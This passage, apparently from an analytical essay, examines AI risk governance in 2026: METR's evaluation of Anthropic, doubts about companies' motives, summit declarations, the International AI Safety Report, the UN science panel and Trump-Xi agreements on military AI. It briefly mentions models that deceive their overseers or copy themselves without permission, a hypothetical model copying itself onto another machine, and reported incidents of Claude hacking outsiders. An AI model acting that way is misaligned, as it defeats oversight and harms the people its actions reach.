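Anthropic has since given METR more access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that from 15 October six METR staff could use nearly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk team, and that the company could not veto their risk analysis. METR released the first results on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

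METR's better access came with heavier redaction. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason if one fears a race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would also give it. Either way, readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot examine the evidence that was removed.

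Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR should not be trusted very far. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks.

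The objections about METR's authority are strong, but its published work weakens those about its honesty. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A reviewer that only wanted to please the company would probably not have written that. But METR fills only part of the gap. It needs an invitation, so a company with something to hide can refuse to give one. It also lacks the classified knowledge that government testers can use to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. CAISI has that knowledge, but the public no longer sees its findings.

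### Do companies gain by warning of catastrophe?

Sacks and other critics say that AI companies publicize the dangers of AI for profit. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors. Strict rules burden small competitors most, and a slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares with talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf still agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

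*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, comparing Anthropic's warnings with its conduct over the past year. Anthropic made deals for $500 billion of computing power and spent heavily on using AI to speed up its own research. It dropped its promise to slow down or stop alone if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. It told Congress in a letter, which it later withdrew, that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a configuration mistake. It also circulated a draft bill that would override parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

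Amodei replied with a list of choices that had cost the company money. Anthropic supported California's AI safety law when such laws were unpopular, delayed its Mythos model, put strong biological safeguards on its products, refused to sell to Chinese companies and fought the Pentagon. He called the spending ordinary business, said the company had dropped its promise because it needed flexibility, and admitted that it could have handled the letter and the bill better. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

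A warning about AI is weak evidence of sincerity if whoever gives it benefits from it. Investors do not obviously reward Anthropic's caution. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might discount its shares because its legal form obliges it to balance their interests against humanity's. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts that shareholders will complain if a rival releases a stronger model first. Picking a fight with the president just before a share sale is also unlikely to raise the price, and a resignation like Coxon's is even harder to explain as marketing.

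Policy reversals help separate honest experts from conformists, but they are less useful for judging companies. Amodei urged regulation before the Senate in 2023, under Biden, and again in 2026, under Trump, so he was not simply repeating the government's line. But his commercial interest was the same under both presidents, so comparing his positions under each can't show whether it influenced him. A change in his company's position in the AI race might. Amodei now writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was far behind OpenAI, and he began to call for a slower pace only once his company led. He argues that the earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, which is reasonable, but self-interest would also explain the timing.

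Altman and Musk supported him while their companies were behind. Critics can reply that a slowdown lets trailing companies catch up, but a theory that explains support from the leader and from its rivals equally well would fit almost any behaviour, as the Iraq analysts' theory of the aluminium tubes did. The useful test will come if Anthropic loses its lead. If it still asks for binding limits that would keep it in second place, the charge of self-interest will be much harder to sustain.

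## International talks and joint scientific reports on AI risk

A country that restricts its AI companies can fall behind one that does not. Since 2023, governments have tried to agree on a description of AI risk, partly in the hope that this would lead to common rules.

### The wording of the summit declarations

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 countries present, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The signatories did not mention extinction or estimate how likely such harm was, so a government that thought disaster very unlikely could also sign.

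| Meeting | What signatories wrote about catastrophe | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI could do "catastrophic" harm | Nobody present |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Models might help build weapons or evade human oversight | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing | United States, Britain |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | No leading AI power |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Models might escape human control | United States, China and most other countries |

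Ministers went furthest in Seoul, where 27 countries and the EU signed a statement naming specific dangers, such as models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves without permission. They planned to work out before the next summit how much risk would be too much. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to set such limits for their own models. China's delegates took part in the ministers' talks but did not sign the statement.

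The governments did not produce their limits by the next summit, in Paris. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement there on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States refused, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. The British prime minister's office found the text too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. The Americans gave no formal reason, but Vice President Vance had just told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

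In Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries signed a non-binding call for secure and trustworthy AI. The United States signed even though Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions were compatible because the declaration did not set up any governance. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi, while the warning of catastrophe disappeared. Dropping the warning may not be why more countries signed, since Britain had invited only a small group and India invited almost everyone.

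### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AI institute provides its staff. The interim edition of May 2024 had 75 contributors, the first full edition of January 2025 had 96, and the second, of February 2026, had more than 100. Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decide what goes in.

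Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated panel members for the 2025 International AI Safety Report, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report came out nine days after Trump took office, so its American backing dated from the Biden administration. The United States did not back the 2026 edition. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, told *Time* that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version. Governments could not require him to remove text in return for their support.

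The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes the disagreement among experts about catastrophic risk. Some consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This description is honest, but a minister who reads it does not learn how many experts hold each view.

Bengio warns publicly about extinction, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that his drafts lean toward alarm. Panel member Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland made a similar complaint in the interim edition, objecting that its language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. Like the footnotes to the Iraq estimate, the printed dissent lets readers see where an insider disagreed, but they cannot see which other comments Bengio's team rejected.

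### What governments add and remove when they approve a text

The 195 member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have much more control over its reports. Scientists write the long chapters, and then government officials go through the short summary sentence by sentence until nobody objects. The scientists in the room can refuse any change that contradicts the chapters.

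In a 2016 paper in *Science Advances*, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of these summaries. They found that recent summaries grew by 17% to 53% during approval, mostly because officials and authors added explanation and examples. Summaries shrank only where the subject was politically sensitive and officials could not agree. Mach and some of her co-authors had helped run part of the IPCC, so they had an interest in a favourable result, but others can easily check a word count.

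In April 2014, government officials met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC report on climate change. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that they accepted his part of the summary only after cutting almost three quarters of it. Many of the officials also negotiated climate treaties, and they resisted wording that might weaken their position in the next round. They also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income, which could have suggested who should pay. The full chapters kept this material, but few ministers read them.

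Sentences that every government approves are very credible, especially when a government accepts something against its own interest, as an oil exporter does when it agrees that people are warming the planet. Readers can infer little from a sentence's absence, however. Suppose each government independently has a 1% chance of vetoing a true but awkward sentence. The sentence would have a 74% chance of surviving with 30 governments, but only a 14% chance with 195. Real officials bargain and follow one another's lead, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a larger body would lose more true sentences.

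A government that approves a summary can still disown it. In October 2018 American officials approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, but said this did not mean they endorsed its findings. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report. Other governments can quote an approved summary to embarrass a reluctant government, but they cannot use it to force that government to act.

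If governments approved the AI report in the same way, an American delegate who felt bound by Trump's "hoax" posts might block every sentence about an AI takeover. Other delegates might object to comparisons of how often American and Chinese models fail safety tests, or to findings about models that anyone can download. Governments can act on a report without approving it this way. Scientists write the ozone treaty's assessments themselves, and the treaty's parties have still used those assessments to tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, though ozone is easier to measure than the risk of an AI takeover.

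### The UN's scientific panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue, in which governments discuss rules for AI, and a scientific panel to assess AI's risks. The South Korean outlet iNews24 reports that the first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years and produce one summary report a year, which governments do not approve line by line. The panel covers only non-military AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons.

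The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two Americans joined it anyway, so US opposition has not cut scientists off from one another as the First World War did.

Pressure on the panel could also come from people who fear AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed its members, and on 16 September he listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats to the world, according to *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Panel members therefore know his opinion, just as Trump's science advisers know Trump's. He has less power over them than Trump has over federal scientists, since he does not run their universities or pay for their research.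 But a member who hoped for another UN post might hesitate to call the threat exaggerated.

### New York, Paris and Bridgetown

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said his Justice Department would watch the technology closely. Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had just called for regulation of AI and large technology companies. Guterres pointed out that Cold War rivals had cooperated to manage a shared danger.

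Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that even Xi disagreed with Trump's wish to leave AI alone. Trump did stand out among the main speakers, but his critics did not share one view of the danger. iNews24 reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France worried about becoming a vassal of the great powers and wanted countries to pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model. Someone who mainly feared losing control of AI might well oppose that project, since nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released.

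Macron gathered a smaller group in November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text of the declaration, which the French call the Paris Call, and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, although the US government did not. Google and Meta are not on the list. China, Germany and India are also missing, so the American absence was not unusual.

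The signatories restored a concern that had disappeared from the summit texts, naming risks from models' growing autonomy and from misalignment, "including loss of control". They promised common evaluation methods, shared warnings about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, which is close to what Senator Budd had asked the American testing unit to do.

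*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the text as weak. The criticism is fair, because developers promised to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and nobody set a deadline or a common limit. The whistleblower channels could still be valuable, however serious the danger turns out to be.

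On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to create a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted independent oversight and more openness about accidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). In September, he had warned that isolated pauses would not work if nobody could verify them.

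Participants at Bridgetown supported keeping advanced models under human control, but many governments also prioritized shared pools of AI chips for poorer regions. A framework that offered poorer countries computing power would probably attract more signatures, but readers could then no longer assume that each signature reflected concern about catastrophe.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their talks on AI guardrails in Beijing in May ended without a signed agreement, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). On 24 September, before they met in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported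 that Xi called for AI safeguards at the White House that day, which suggests that Trump misdescribed China's position.

Two days later both governments said they would open a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence."

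Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne published the Reuters report of the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese government posted a different account on its website, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Xinhua reported Trump's remark that he does not support Taiwan's independence, but it reported no agreement on military AI. It still used the term "artificial intelligence".

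The omission does not prove that Bessent invented the agreement. Xi may have accepted the idea in conversation without wanting China bound to it in writing, or Bessent may have taken Xi's general remark about human control as a promise about weapons. Still, the 2026 agreement looks weak compared with the one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments recorded it in their accounts of the meeting.

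Bessent also gave two descriptions of the agreement. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target. He later said that no *major* military operation should start without a human, which would let drones choose their own targets once a person had started one. Guterres asks for the stricter version, and told the Security Council on 24 November that humans must keep control of the decision to kill on the battlefield, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

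Even the strict version does not specify how much a person has to do. An officer who approved 1,000 targets in a day would have less than a minute and a half for each. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

### Do talks need an agreed view of the danger?

Some advocates of a treaty think that governments first need to agree on how dangerous AI is. The best support for this comes from game theory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from losing control on the same scale. It assumes that racing brings a 15% chance of a catastrophe that would ruin both states.

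In a simplified version, two states are evenly matched, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 0. A state that races alone always wins, but with a 15% chance of losing control. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that thinks losing control would be as bad as winning would be good expects 0.70 from racing alone (0.85 − 0.15), so it races. A state that thinks losing control would be five times as bad expects only 0.10 (0.85 − 0.75), so it prefers to pause if its rival does. But if its rival holds the first view and races, a state that pauses is certain to lose and is still exposed to the catastrophe, so it races too, and one sceptical government is therefore enough to prevent a pause.

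The two governments do not have to agree on the numbers. A state that puts the chance of catastrophe at only 1%, but the harm at 100 times the value of winning, expects −0.01 from racing alone (0.99 − 1) and also prefers to pause. Each government only has to think privately that the expected loss is large enough to justify pausing. A joint declaration could help convince each that the other thinks so, but it would be poor evidence if either had signed for show.

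Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more likely because concern about AI is rising. Their evidence comes largely from researchers, campaigners and opinion polls, but their model depends on what leaders think, and Trump called the danger a hoax four months after the paper came out. They acknowledge that a real agreement would also need a way to check that nobody cheats. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, though anyone can check their mathematics.

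Events since 2023 support the claim less well. American and Chinese officials signed the same warning at Bletchley, but it did not lead to binding limits. Earlier, the United States and the Soviet Union broadly accepted the warning of a nuclear winter but kept building weapons.

The rival view is that governments can agree on narrow rules while disagreeing about extinction. The 2024 nuclear agreement is an imperfect test of this, because Biden's government had accepted much of the warning about AI. The incident channel is a better test, because Trump agreed to it less than two weeks after calling an AI takeover a hoax, and both governments confirmed it. Governments can also adopt safety measures at home for reasons other than extinction. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a memorandum of 6 June in which Trump required rigorous testing of AI systems used for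 national security. He said this would protect American soldiers.

These narrow agreements may have been easy to reach because they required governments to give up little. No general wants a machine to start a war without orders, so a promise to keep humans involved may not change what either army does. People who fear losing control of AI most want to slow the development of more capable models, and such rules would not do that.

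Narrow rules also reopen the dispute over AI risk on a smaller scale. Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel. If a Chinese company found that one of its models had copied itself onto another machine in the same building, an official who thinks an AI takeover is impossible would see a software fault, while one who fears it would see a near miss that the other country should hear about. The channel can work only if both sides agree on a list of events to report. They could do so without agreeing on how likely extinction is, much as airlines report near misses without estimating next year's crash deaths.

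American conduct suggests that US support for an agreement depends as much on the forum as on its view of the risk. Trump's government voted against the UN panel and rejected global rules, but it signed the Delhi declaration and made its own arrangements with China. Guterres's framework might therefore fail even if Trump changed his mind about the danger, because he would still object to the UN overseeing American companies. Negotiators finished the ozone treaty nine months after formal talks began, so one year is not impossibly short. But the United States was pushing for that treaty, and it is now the main opponent of a global framework for AI.

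Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Reuters and Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If both governments then publish the same sentence on military AI, the second view will have much stronger support. If only Washington mentions it again, Beijing has probably not made the promise Bessent described.
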